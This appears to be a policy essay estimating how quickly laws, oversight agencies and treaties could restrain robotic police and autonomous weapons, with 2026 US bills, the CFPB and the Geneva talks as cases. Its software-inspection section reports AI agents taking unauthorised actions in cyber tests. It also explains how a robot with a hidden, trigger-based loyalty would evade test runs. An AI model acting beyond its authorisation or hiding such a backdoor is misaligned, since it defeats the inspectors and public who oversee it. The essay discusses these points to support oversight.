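Laws that grant power tend to pass faster than laws that limit it, partly because a government seeking power is pushing its own bill, often with a text ready. The Justice Department had wanted some of the powers in the PATRIOT Act for years before 2001. A limit usually starts with legislators, who first have to find out what happened and then need either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Richard Nixon vetoed the War Powers Resolution, and Congress overrode him in November 1973, when he was politically weak, 18 days after he had forced out the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Jimmy Carter, however, supported the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978.

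The laws on using troops at home are the closest to robotic enforcement, and they are the exception to the pattern. In a 2006 defence bill, Congress made it easier for the president to use soldiers to restore order after a disaster. State governors objected, and Congress repealed the change 15 months later. Limiting the power took about as long as granting it had. Governors are powerful and have a stake in who controls force in their states, so reformers who want to limit robotic police could seek their support.

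An emergency law can also make later limits easier to pass if legislators give it an expiry date. Several of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers were set to lapse unless Congress renewed them. When the section behind the bulk collection of phone records expired on 1 June 2015, the government wanted the lost powers back, which gave supporters of reform leverage. The next day, Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection. If a riot or attack led Congress to approve robotic police, opponents could use an expiry date to get another vote without waiting for a scandal.

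A government may not need a new law to start using robotic police, however. American police departments can buy most equipment under their existing powers and budgets.

### Where the 2026 bills stand

Congress is now considering several proposed laws on the most advanced AI systems, which show how long the stages before a vote can take. LawAI, a legal research institute, says the first of them came from months of negotiation between Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that their 269-page discussion draft, published on 4 June, would have overridden, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models. It would also have required large developers to plan for risks before releasing a model and to report serious safety incidents.

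Obernolte introduced a version of it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. That same week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation.

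*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals under consideration by early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor.
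- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is the only one with sponsors from both parties.

The SAFE AI Act is still a draft, and its sponsors are asking experts for comments on the text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could order a company to halt a dangerous model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this the bill's biggest problem.

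Whatever Congress has not passed by early January 2027 dies with the session, and sponsors will have to introduce it again. The Democrats will then control Congress under a Republican president, so government will be divided. Suppose the sponsors introduce the SAFE AI Act in January and it moves as fast as the Affordable Care Act did from its official introduction, with Hughes and Carlson's 60 days added for divided government:

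187 + 60 = 247 days, or about 8 months

8 + 18 = 26 months

The president would sign the bill in September 2027, and most of its measures would start in March 2029. If AGI arrives before 2028, as Lifland and colleagues think it well might, much of the law would take effect only afterwards. Even this schedule is fast, since it assumes that the bill passes, the president signs it and the regulator needs no more than 18 months to write the detailed rules. The average in GAO's sample was four years.

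The states have moved faster. California's legislature passed a safety bill for advanced AI in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a softer one, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, about 23 months after a senator introduced the original bill. New York's RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027, about 22 months after its introduction. Illinois passed its law in July 2026. It also takes effect in January 2027, but its requirement for yearly outside audits doesn't begin until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

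AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws as rules on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. These duties are fairly light, which helps explain the speed. A company can publish a safety plan without waiting for an agency to write a standard. Some work continues after the law takes effect. More than a year after California passed SB 53, Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) discussed the choices the state still faced in putting it into practice.

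### Limits on police robots

The three federal proposals regulate companies that develop AI models. Hashim and colleagues mention no provision in any of them that would limit police robots or autonomous weapons in domestic policing. A regulator with the power to block a dangerous model might stop a company from selling the software for a robot force. But the SAFE AI Act would give its emergency power to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can fire at any time. That power could restrain a company acting against the president's wishes far more easily than one working for the president.

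The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, a federal law, already makes it a crime to use "any part of the Army" to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress has authorised it. That wording seems to cover the army's machines as well as its people, so this check would take no time to build. But the Act has large gaps. Congress has authorised the use of troops against insurrections, and the Act does not apply to police forces, which could buy their own robots.

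States have dealt with police machines more directly. In 2015 a North Dakota legislator proposed banning weapons on police drones. After the police lobbied, the legislature banned only lethal weapons. As with facial recognition in Europe, the people the law was meant to limit got an exception. The law took effect that August, about seven months after the proposal.

In 2021 California passed AB 481, a law that requires police to get approval from an elected local body, such as a city council, for a written policy on their military equipment, including remotely piloted ground vehicles and drones. A legislator introduced the bill in February 2021, and police departments had to start seeking approval by May 2022, 15 months later. The law didn't require a new agency because city councils already existed. It doesn't ban any equipment. In 2022 San Francisco's elected supervisors voted under the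 law to let police use robots for deadly force, then reversed the decision a week later after protests.

In 2023 two Massachusetts legislators proposed a broader bill to ban the sale and use of armed robots, with exceptions for the military and for police bomb squads. Boston Dynamics, which makes robots in the state, and the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union both supported the bill, but it died when the session ended.

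## Timing a new oversight agency

All three main AI bills before Congress would create a new regulator. Passing one would start another wait, because the agency could not stop anything until it had legal powers in force, money, staff, a head who could sign its decisions, and access to what it oversees. It would also have to issue its first binding decision.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, step by step

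The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) oversees American banks and lenders. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, suggested such an agency in 2007. The Treasury formally proposed it in June 2009, and Barack Obama signed the law creating it on 21 July 2010.

| What the CFPB needed | When it had it | Time since the law |
|---|---|---|
| Money | July 2010 | none |
| Power over large banks, and access to examine them | July 2011 | 12 months |
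| A head, appointed without the Senate | January 2012 | 17 months |
| Power over other lenders | January 2012 | 17 months |
| A staff of 889 | June 2012 | 23 months |
| A first public enforcement order | July 2012 | 24 months |
| A head confirmed by the Senate | July 2013 | 3 years |

The bureau got its money before its powers because the law lets it draw on the earnings of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, instead of asking Congress for a budget every year. The Treasury Secretary could choose a date for the powers to start between six and 18 months after the signing, and chose 12 months (Congressional Research Service, 2011).

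On that date the bureau took over work from seven existing bodies, according to the CFPB's *Financial audit*, and it began examining large banks the same month. It also had new power over payday lenders and mortgage companies, but could not use it until it had a director (Congressional Research Service, *The Early Agenda of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*). Republican senators refused to confirm anybody unless Congress replaced the single director with a commission. In January 2012 Obama bypassed them by appointing Richard Cordray during what he considered a Senate recess.

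Obama's appointment of Cordray was risky. In 2014 the Supreme Court struck down three appointments Obama had made to another agency the day he appointed Cordray. By then the Senate had confirmed Cordray, who had formally reapproved his earlier decisions.

The bureau issued its first public order on 18 July 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *A Brief Overview of Actions Taken by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* reports that Capital One had to refund about $140 million to 2 million customers and pay a $25 million penalty. Counting from the Treasury's proposal, the inherited powers took about two years to put in place, the new powers about two and a half, and the first order just over three.

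### Opening quickly by absorbing other agencies

George W. Bush proposed the Department of Homeland Security in June 2002 and signed the law creating it on 25 November. According to the Homeland Security Digital Library's *Homeland Security Act of 2002*, the department opened on 1 March 2003, 96 days after the signing and less than nine months after the proposal. It could open so fast because 22 existing agencies moved into it, and customs officers and border guards kept doing the same jobs under a new name.

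Making the merged Department of Homeland Security (DHS) work well took far longer. GAO put the merger on its list of high-risk government programmes in 2003, and it was still there in 2007. GAO estimated that large organisations need at least five to seven years to complete such a change, according to American City & County's *GAO Report Finds DHS Performance Lacking*. GAO's *DHS Management* page, archived in January 2021, still described considerable work to do. The DHS timeline is probably a worst case, because a unit of 50 robot inspectors inside an existing audit office would have much less to merge.

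Homeland Security also uses force, so its quick creation fits the pattern of governments gaining new powers faster than reformers can win limits on them. Its founding law included one small check, an officer to look into civil-rights complaints against the department. In March 2025 the department dismissed nearly everyone in that office. Putting an inspector inside the organisation it inspects saves time, but gives that organisation's head control over the inspector's job.

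### An oversight board with no members

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews whether American counterterrorism programmes respect privacy. It can read secret files and publish its findings, but it can't order an agency to stop.

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in December 2004 and placed it inside the White House. Its members took office in March 2006. A year later White House staff made more than 200 changes to its first report to Congress, and one of the members resigned over it. In August 2007 Congress remade the board as an independent agency and ended the old members' terms from January 2008.

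The board's seats then stood empty for four and a half years. The Senate did not act on Bush's nominations, and Obama was slow to make any. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, thought letters from members of Congress might have finally gotten the White House to vet a candidate. The Senate confirmed four part-time members in August 2012 and the full-time chair in May 2013. The board published its first major report, on the bulk collection of phone records, in January 2014, almost six and a half years after the law that remade it.

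### A British institute with no legal powers

Britain's AI Security Institute started much faster. The government set up its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, in April 2023, according to Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November. By February 2024, ten months after the taskforce started, the institute had begun testing advanced models before their release. It published its first technical results that May and took its present name in February 2025.

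The UK's AI Safety Institute needed no Act of Parliament, and no legislature had to confirm its head. Without an Act, though, it could not compel anyone. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute "is not a regulator", that companies share information voluntarily, and that it is not responsible for decisions to release a model. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, and the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)).

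The system was still voluntary a year later. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended it without ruling out a law. Narayan pointed out that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI already give the institute early access to their main models. Another MP, quoted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, complained that the institute's testing had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. In September, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported new calls to give the institute a basis in law.

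An institute like this can issue warnings, which may be enough to stop a company that cares about its reputation. Warnings would do little to stop a government that had already decided to use the robots.

### Bodies that investigate the police

Police complaints bodies are the nearest existing model for overseeing robotic police. In January 1997 Maurice Hayes, whom the British government had asked to review the complaints system in Northern Ireland, recommended an independent ombudsman with its own investigators. Parliament passed the law in July 1998, and the office opened on 6 November 2000. This took nearly four years, even though the peace process had made police reform a high political priority. The ombudsman could take complaints from the first day, and thirteen months later she published a severely critical report on how the police had handled the 1998 Omagh bombing.

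England and Wales were somewhat quicker. The government introduced a bill for an Independent Police Complaints Commission in January 2002, and the commission replaced a weaker body in April 2004. Its first major test came in July 2005, when officers shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes at a London Underground station after mistaking him for a suicide bomber. The commission had a legal duty to investigate, but the head of London's police asked the government to keep it out. Its investigators could not begin for several days, despite their legal right of access. A similar delay in investigating a robotic officer could do more damage, because software is easier to alter than a physical scene.

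New York's civilian board was created and abolished faster than any of the others. In 1966, within months of taking office, Mayor John Lindsay put a civilian majority on the police department's complaints board by executive order. The police union forced a referendum, and voters ended the arrangement that November. The city did not get an all-civilian board until 1993.

### Which kinds of body start soonest

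These cases suggest that giving new duties to an existing body is quickest, because it already has staff and a budget. Setting up a new advisory body seems to come next, since it needs no legislation, and setting up an independent body that can compel people seems to take longest. The table adds the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an American financial regulator.

| Body | Can it compel? | Proposal to first use |
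|---|---|---|
| SEC | yes | 5 months |
| Department of Homeland Security | yes | 9 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | no | 10 months |
| CFPB | yes | 2 years 1 month |
| Police complaints commission, England and Wales | yes | 2 years 3 months |
| Police ombudsman, Northern Ireland | yes | 3 years 10 months |
| PCLOB, as remade in 2007 | no | 5 years 7 months |

Five of the seven fit. The SEC doesn't, since it was a new independent commission with strong powers, yet legislators introduced the bill in February 1934 and the commissioners first met on 2 July. PCLOB is the opposite exception, an advisory board that took longer than any of the bodies with powers of compulsion. (The table counts to the day it had enough members to do business.)

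Franklin Roosevelt wanted the SEC and appointed its members 24 days after signing the law. The agency also received experienced staff from the Federal Trade Commission, which had been enforcing an earlier securities law. PCLOB had no such staff to inherit, and presidents had to nominate the members who would review their own programmes. The order therefore works as a first guess for bodies that the government is content to have. When a body is meant to restrain the person who appoints its members, the appointments affect the timing more than the type of body does, and they can add years.

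Seven hand-picked cases can't support a precise estimate. They also leave out every proposed agency that no legislature created, so the real odds of creating one are worse than the table implies.

Using existing auditors could avoid some of the delay. A congressional committee can ask GAO to examine a robot programme without passing a law, and the audit could begin within weeks. But GAO can't order a programme to stop, and agencies don't always answer its questions. When GAO examined the CFPB this year, the bureau answered many questions but none about trends in supervision.

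### How a working agency lapses

A check can be ready in time and then stop working before anybody needs it. The simplest way is to leave its seats empty.

On 27 January 2025 the White House dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), leaving it with one part-time member, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy group. Travis LeBlanc, one of those dismissed, told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the board needs at least three members to do business. LeBlanc and another member, Edward Felten, sued. A district court ruled in May 2025 that their removal was unlawful, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling in July. The appeal then waited for the Supreme Court to decide a similar case about the FTC. In November 2026, almost 22 months after the dismissals, James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*,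 was still urging the appeals court to side with the members.

The board had been here before. It also lacked a quorum from January 2017 to October 2018. (The trade association CCIA called that gap more than two years, which is a few months too long.) Adding up the three long gaps to September 2025, when the board's *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) confirmed that it still had no quorum, gives

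54 + 21 + 8 = 83 months out of 211, or 39%

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) could not act as a board for nearly two-fifths of the time between January 2008 and September 2025. Some work continues during these gaps. For example, PCLOB's *Events and Press* lists a 2026 report on a major surveillance law.

The Supreme Court has since made dismissals much easier. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) summarises the ruling of 29 June 2026, which held that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. For the previous 91 years, Congress could require a good reason for removal, such as neglect of duty. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that nothing now stops a president from removing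 the other party's commissioners and leaving their seats vacant. Blacksberg's *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?* (2026) reports that by 10 July Donald Trump had removed every member of the commission, which helps states run elections.

A president can also fill the director's seat and still keep the agency idle. Since early 2025 a series of acting directors has run the CFPB. One was Russell Vought, who was also the White House budget director. When his term ended in August 2026, the bureau's chief legal officer took over (Berry 2026, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*). GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on 1 December, found that the bureau had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It has started one new case under its new priorities, compared with eight to 56 a year before.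 Its staff has fallen by almost 40%. The CFPB says it wants to reduce the burden on business and respect the limits of its authority. The bureau took three years to issue its first order and lost most of its activity in less than two.

Agencies can prepare for vacancies on their boards. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between unions and employers, spent most of 2025 without a quorum. Soon after regaining one, it authorised its regional directors to process charges and run union elections if it lost its quorum again, Proskauer reports. A robot inspectorate could similarly let career inspectors take a robot out of service without a board vote.

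That would not protect the inspectors from a president who can replace their superiors. In its ruling, the Court did not decide whether presidents can dismiss the heads of bodies that belong to Congress, such as GAO, but a 1986 decision bars Congress from giving an officer it can remove the job of carrying out the law. Such a body could therefore inspect and report, but orders would have to come from a court, whose judges a president can't dismiss, or from state and city bodies, which don't answer to the president. Countries without this rule have more freedom, although their governments can still weaken an agency by withholding money or not appointing members.

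### Inspecting the software inside a robot

Someone inspecting a police robot has to find out what it would do under orders that nobody has given yet, whereas a police investigator can interview witnesses and examine a bullet. Broadly, the inspectors would obtain the software, test it, and record its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. They would then check that the robots on the street have the same fingerprint, and repeat the work after every update.

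Few people can test the AI in robotic police and soldiers. When the chair of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce arrived in June 2023, the department responsible had about 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher experienced in frontier AI. The taskforce fixed this within months by recruiting intensively, and AGI could later do much of the testing. But inspectors who used an AI system from the robot's supplier would have to trust that supplier for both the robot and the test.

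Testing also takes many attempts. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute ran AI agents through 122 cyber tests and found that they took actions nobody had authorised in ten of them, eWeek reports. A fault that common shows up quickly. If a robot misbehaved once in a thousand runs, the chance that 122 runs would reveal it is

1 − 0.999¹²² ≈ 11%

and inspectors would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance. Simulations make that affordable. They would probably not reveal a hidden loyalty, though, since a robot built to obey one person's secret command would behave perfectly in every run that left the command out. To find one, inspectors would need to study the program itself and how its maker trained it.

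Regulators would also have to decide whether tests of a robot should include its command system. eWeek raises a similar question about AI agents, where a test might cover the model alone or the model together with its tools and permissions. Testing that a robot's software refuses illegal orders offers little assurance if whoever runs the control room can replace that software.

Secrecy makes all of this harder. The British founding paper argued that only governments can test for national-security dangers, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. An independent inspectorate would need security clearances and classified files from the government it was inspecting, and that government could be slow to provide them. Companies also keep secrets, and the same paper observed that outsiders could not verify the results of the tests companies ran on their own models.

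The last difficulty is dependence on the supplier. A British minister told MPs that the institute has early access because developers respect it, according to Westminster Brief. That access therefore depends on the developers' continued respect. Researchers at Oxford warned Parliament in July that Britain can't rely on continued access to the most advanced AI (Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026)). If a country imports its robots, the only people able to explain the robots' software could be employees of a foreign company, bound by a foreign government's export rules.

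The institute took ten months to start testing models, even though its suppliers were willing and no weapons were involved. A team inspecting robots would probably need at least a year, and longer if the manufacturer or the army fought it in court. Some of that work could begin before a law passes. A government, or a state with its own police, could recruit specialists, get them security clearances and let them practise on the robots it already owns.

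## Timing an arms-control treaty

A national inspectorate can check only its own country's robots, and a government is unlikely to limit those while its rivals build more. An arms-control treaty limits several countries at once. Governments have taken from three months to 17 years to negotiate such treaties and bring them into force, and one finished in 1996 still isn't in force.

### The stages of a treaty

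A treaty usually starts with a mandate, in which a group of governments agrees to work on a subject. A mandate only to discuss the subject can run for years without anyone writing a rule. Once diplomats have negotiated a text, governments sign it, but a country normally isn't bound until it ratifies the treaty under its own law. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must agree.

An arms-control treaty enters into force once the number of countries set in its text have ratified it. Some treaties then need international inspectors. Under others, each country monitors the rest with its own satellites and sensors, which diplomats call national technical means.

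Governments often discuss a weapon for years before they start work on a text, so the table separates discussion from negotiation. The negotiation period begins in the month when governments started work on a text in the talks that produced the treaty.

| Treaty | Earlier talk from | Negotiation began | Signed | In force | Months to negotiate | Months from signing to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
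| Partial Test Ban (nuclear tests, except underground) | 1954 | July 1963 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 1 | 2 |
| Mine Ban (anti-personnel mines) | 1993 | October 1996 | December 1997 | March 1999 | 14 | 15 |
| Cluster Munitions | 2001 | February 2007 | December 2008 | August 2010 | 22 | 20 |
| Non-Proliferation (spread of nuclear weapons) | 1958 | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 35 | 20 |
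| Biological Weapons | 1968 | July 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 33 | 35 |
| INF (American and Soviet medium-range missiles) | 1979 | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 73 | 6 |
| Chemical Weapons | 1968 | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 154 | 51 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban (all nuclear tests) | 1954 | January 1994 | September 1996 | not in force | 32 | over 360 so far |

The seven treaties in force took a median of 55 months, or about four and a half years, to go from the start of negotiation to entry into force. Including the discussion before negotiation, the median is nine years. The date when discussion began is partly a matter of judgement, but moving it by a year or two would make little difference.

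The table leaves out treaties that governments never finished writing. For example, governments agreed in 1995 to negotiate a ban on making material for nuclear bombs, but they have barely begun.

### Why some treaties came quickly

The Partial Test Ban took three months because its negotiators dropped the hardest question, how to verify a ban on underground tests. The United States and the Soviet Union had argued for years about inspections to tell underground nuclear tests from earthquakes. Early in 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviets offered three. In July the two countries and Britain met in Moscow and agreed in 11 days to ban tests everywhere except underground. Each side could detect the banned tests from outside the other's territory. France and China did not join and later tested in the atmosphere.

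Having few parties helps, but it doesn't guarantee a quick treaty. The INF Treaty had only two parties, yet the Soviet Union walked out of the talks in November 1983 and stayed away for more than a year. In February 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped insisting that the treaty be tied to a deal on missile defence, and the two sides signed it nine months later. Once both leaders wanted a treaty, agreeing on unusually intrusive inspections did not delay it for long, and the inspections began a month after it entered into force.

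The Mine Ban and Cluster Munitions treaties each have over a hundred members, yet governments completed both quickly. In both cases, willing governments moved negotiations out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which governments can add separate agreements, called protocols, on particular weapons. The CCW works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. In May 1996 its members restricted landmines but did not ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return in 14 months to sign a ban. They settled the text in Oslo in under three weeks, under a rule that let a two-thirds majority outvote objectors. The United States left the talks after failing to get an exception for its mines in Korea.

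Norway started the cluster munitions talks in the same way, three months after the CCW refused to negotiate on those weapons. By 2026 the resulting treaty had 112 parties, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026). The United States, Russia and China have joined neither this treaty nor the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which are close to Russia and feel threatened by it, have recently quit the Mine Ban Treaty.

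### What slows a treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention took longer than any other treaty in the table that is now in force, largely because its inspections are the most thorough. Ordinary factories make many of the chemicals used in chemical weapons, so negotiators had to work out how inspectors could enter private plants without exposing trade secrets. The convention then needed 65 ratifications and a further 180 days before it could enter into force. A preparatory commission hired and trained inspectors during the wait, and they started work within weeks of the convention taking effect.

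The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme. In 1995 governments began negotiating an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected the draft after six and a half years of talks.

Robots would be at least as hard to inspect as chemicals. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but they can't show whether a drone picks its own targets, and a software update could add or remove that ability overnight. Negotiators could leave inspections out, as the Biological Weapons Convention does, or spend years designing them.

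Ratification thresholds can keep a finished treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty enters into force only when 44 named countries with nuclear reactors have ratified it. Eight never have, including the United States and China, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's network of monitoring stations is already operating, however, and has detected North Korea's nuclear tests. A robot treaty could similarly set up a registry or a testing centre before it became binding.

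*Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (2024) examines ratifications between 1976 and 2020 for more general causes of delay. Countries were slower to join treaties with strong obligations, and slower when they had a military rival, but faster when the text was precise and gave outside bodies a role. The countries most likely to build robot armies have rivals, but negotiators can control how precise a treaty's text is.

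Negotiators can also set an end date. Agreements without one took twice as long to negotiate as short-term agreements, according to *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014), which used a random sample of agreements from several fields. A five-year ban on robotic soldiers might therefore be quicker to negotiate than a permanent one, but it could expire just as factories became able to supply them. A treaty without an end date can also end. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the INF Treaty had no end date, yet the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations.

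### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2013. That spring Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, asked the Human Rights Council for a moratorium on robots that could kill without a human decision. One of his worries was that a state could turn them on demonstrators at home, and he noted that robots don't question their commanders. In November the subject moved from a human-rights body to an arms-control one, when the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) took it up.

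Members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts. The group had to cancel its first session in 2017 because countries had not paid their dues. In 2019 it produced 11 nonbinding guiding principles. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) reported that members agreed only to keep talking at the review conference in December 2021. Amnesty International UK blamed opposition from Russia and the United States in particular for the outcome, and campaigners began to suggest leaving the forum, as supporters of the landmine treaty had done.

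In 2023 the members gave the experts a narrower job, according to the *Final report* (2025) of the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW. The experts were to meet for ten days a year and write, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or a set of guidelines.

In September 2025 three of the forum's regional groups could not name anyone to chair its annual meeting. Uganda's ambassador agreed to chair it on condition that it shrink from three days to one, with no general debate. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

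The experts finished their elements. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired them, told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that they had used 30 days of formal meetings over three years and adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. The United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also includes Austria's complaint that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes that deleted important paragraphs. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how humans should control its weapons.

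Meanwhile, support for a treaty was growing. In September 2025, 42 countries called the draft elements a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 29 October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the CCW to start negotiating. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. They could be outvoted in the General Assembly, but all of them except North Korea belonged to the CCW, where any one member could block a decision.

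Governments brought three timetables to the review conference in November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. The United States proposed a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031. American diplomats argued that countries could apply such a text without waiting for ratification and update it as technology changed.

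The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the decision does not use the word "negotiate", but it has the experts write the instrument itself, in ten days of meetings a year, and report in 2028. They must also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, and they must agree on everything by consensus.

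Switzerland's foreign ministry called the outcome of the Geneva talks a significant step forward, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Ziegler also reports that nearly 100 countries had wanted to negotiate a binding ban. The Science Diplomat summarized the outcome in its headline, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Moving from listing elements to drafting a text is progress, but the countries that objected to a treaty in 2021 kept their veto.

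The experts will meet for 20 days in total before they report, about as long as the landmine negotiators spent in Oslo and almost twice as long as the test-ban negotiators spent in Moscow. More meeting days would help a little, but the main obstacle is that some governments don't want binding rules.

### The earliest a Geneva treaty could apply

If the experts agree in 2028 to recommend a binding protocol and the CCW's members adopt it that November, it would enter into force six months after 20 countries accept it, under the convention's rules. That could be as early as May 2029 if 20 countries accepted it on the first day, but governments usually take many months to ratify a treaty.

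The table gives more realistic dates. Among the treaties that many countries negotiated, the Mine Ban Treaty had the shortest wait between signing and entry into force, at 15 months. The median for the seven in force was 20 months.

November 2028 + 15 months = February 2030

November 2028 + 20 months = July 2030

The CCW and its protocols took longer to enter into force. The convention was concluded in October 1980 and entered into force 38 months later, in December 1983, according to UN News' *Experts wrap up Geneva session on inhumane weapons treaty* (2005). Its 1995 protocol banning blinding lasers took 33 months, and its 2003 protocol on unexploded munitions, the last its members have adopted, took 36. Those two protocols suggest entry into force in the second half of 2031.

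The protocol on blinding lasers is the best precedent for stopping a weapon before armies use it. Governments adopted it after about two years of formal work, before anyone had deployed the lasers on a large scale. But few armies badly wanted blinding lasers, while many want autonomous drones and are already buying nearly autonomous weapons.

The supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate outside the Geneva talks. If they opened negotiations in March 2027, their treaty would enter into force in August 2029 at the pace of the landmine talks, or in September 2030 at the pace of the cluster munitions talks. They could start from the experts' report, which Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes as a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The treaty would probably not bind the United States or Russia, and China, which abstained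 in October, might stay out too.

The earliest realistic date for a binding treaty is therefore early 2030 from Geneva, or mid-2029 outside it. Neither date includes time to set up inspections. Both also assume that governments agree, and the last 13 years give little reason to expect that in a forum with a veto. A treaty in early 2030 would come more than 16 years after the Geneva talks began in 2013.

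### Whether a treaty would cover the police

Even if an autonomous weapons treaty entered into force on time, it might not apply to a ruler who sends robots against protesters. Arms-control treaties mostly regulate war, and those that mention policing often make an exception for it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country's police use tear gas and similar riot-control agents on crowds at home, but bans its soldiers from using them as a method of warfare. The treaty lists law enforcement, "including domestic riot control", among the purposes it permits.

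The CCW has a similar gap. In 2001 its members extended it to cover civil wars as well as international ones, but the amended text expressly excludes riots and isolated acts of violence because they are not armed conflicts. The amendment lets later protocols set a different scope, so diplomats could write one that covers policing, but they show no sign of doing so. Under their new mandate, the experts are to spell out how international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons.

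The text they agreed in September would also miss much of what robotic police do. According to 日本時事新聞, it covers weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention and can cause death, but not cases where a person chooses the particular target and the moment of attack. It therefore excludes a robot that pushes back a crowd or holds someone down, and one that shoots only when an officer presses a button.

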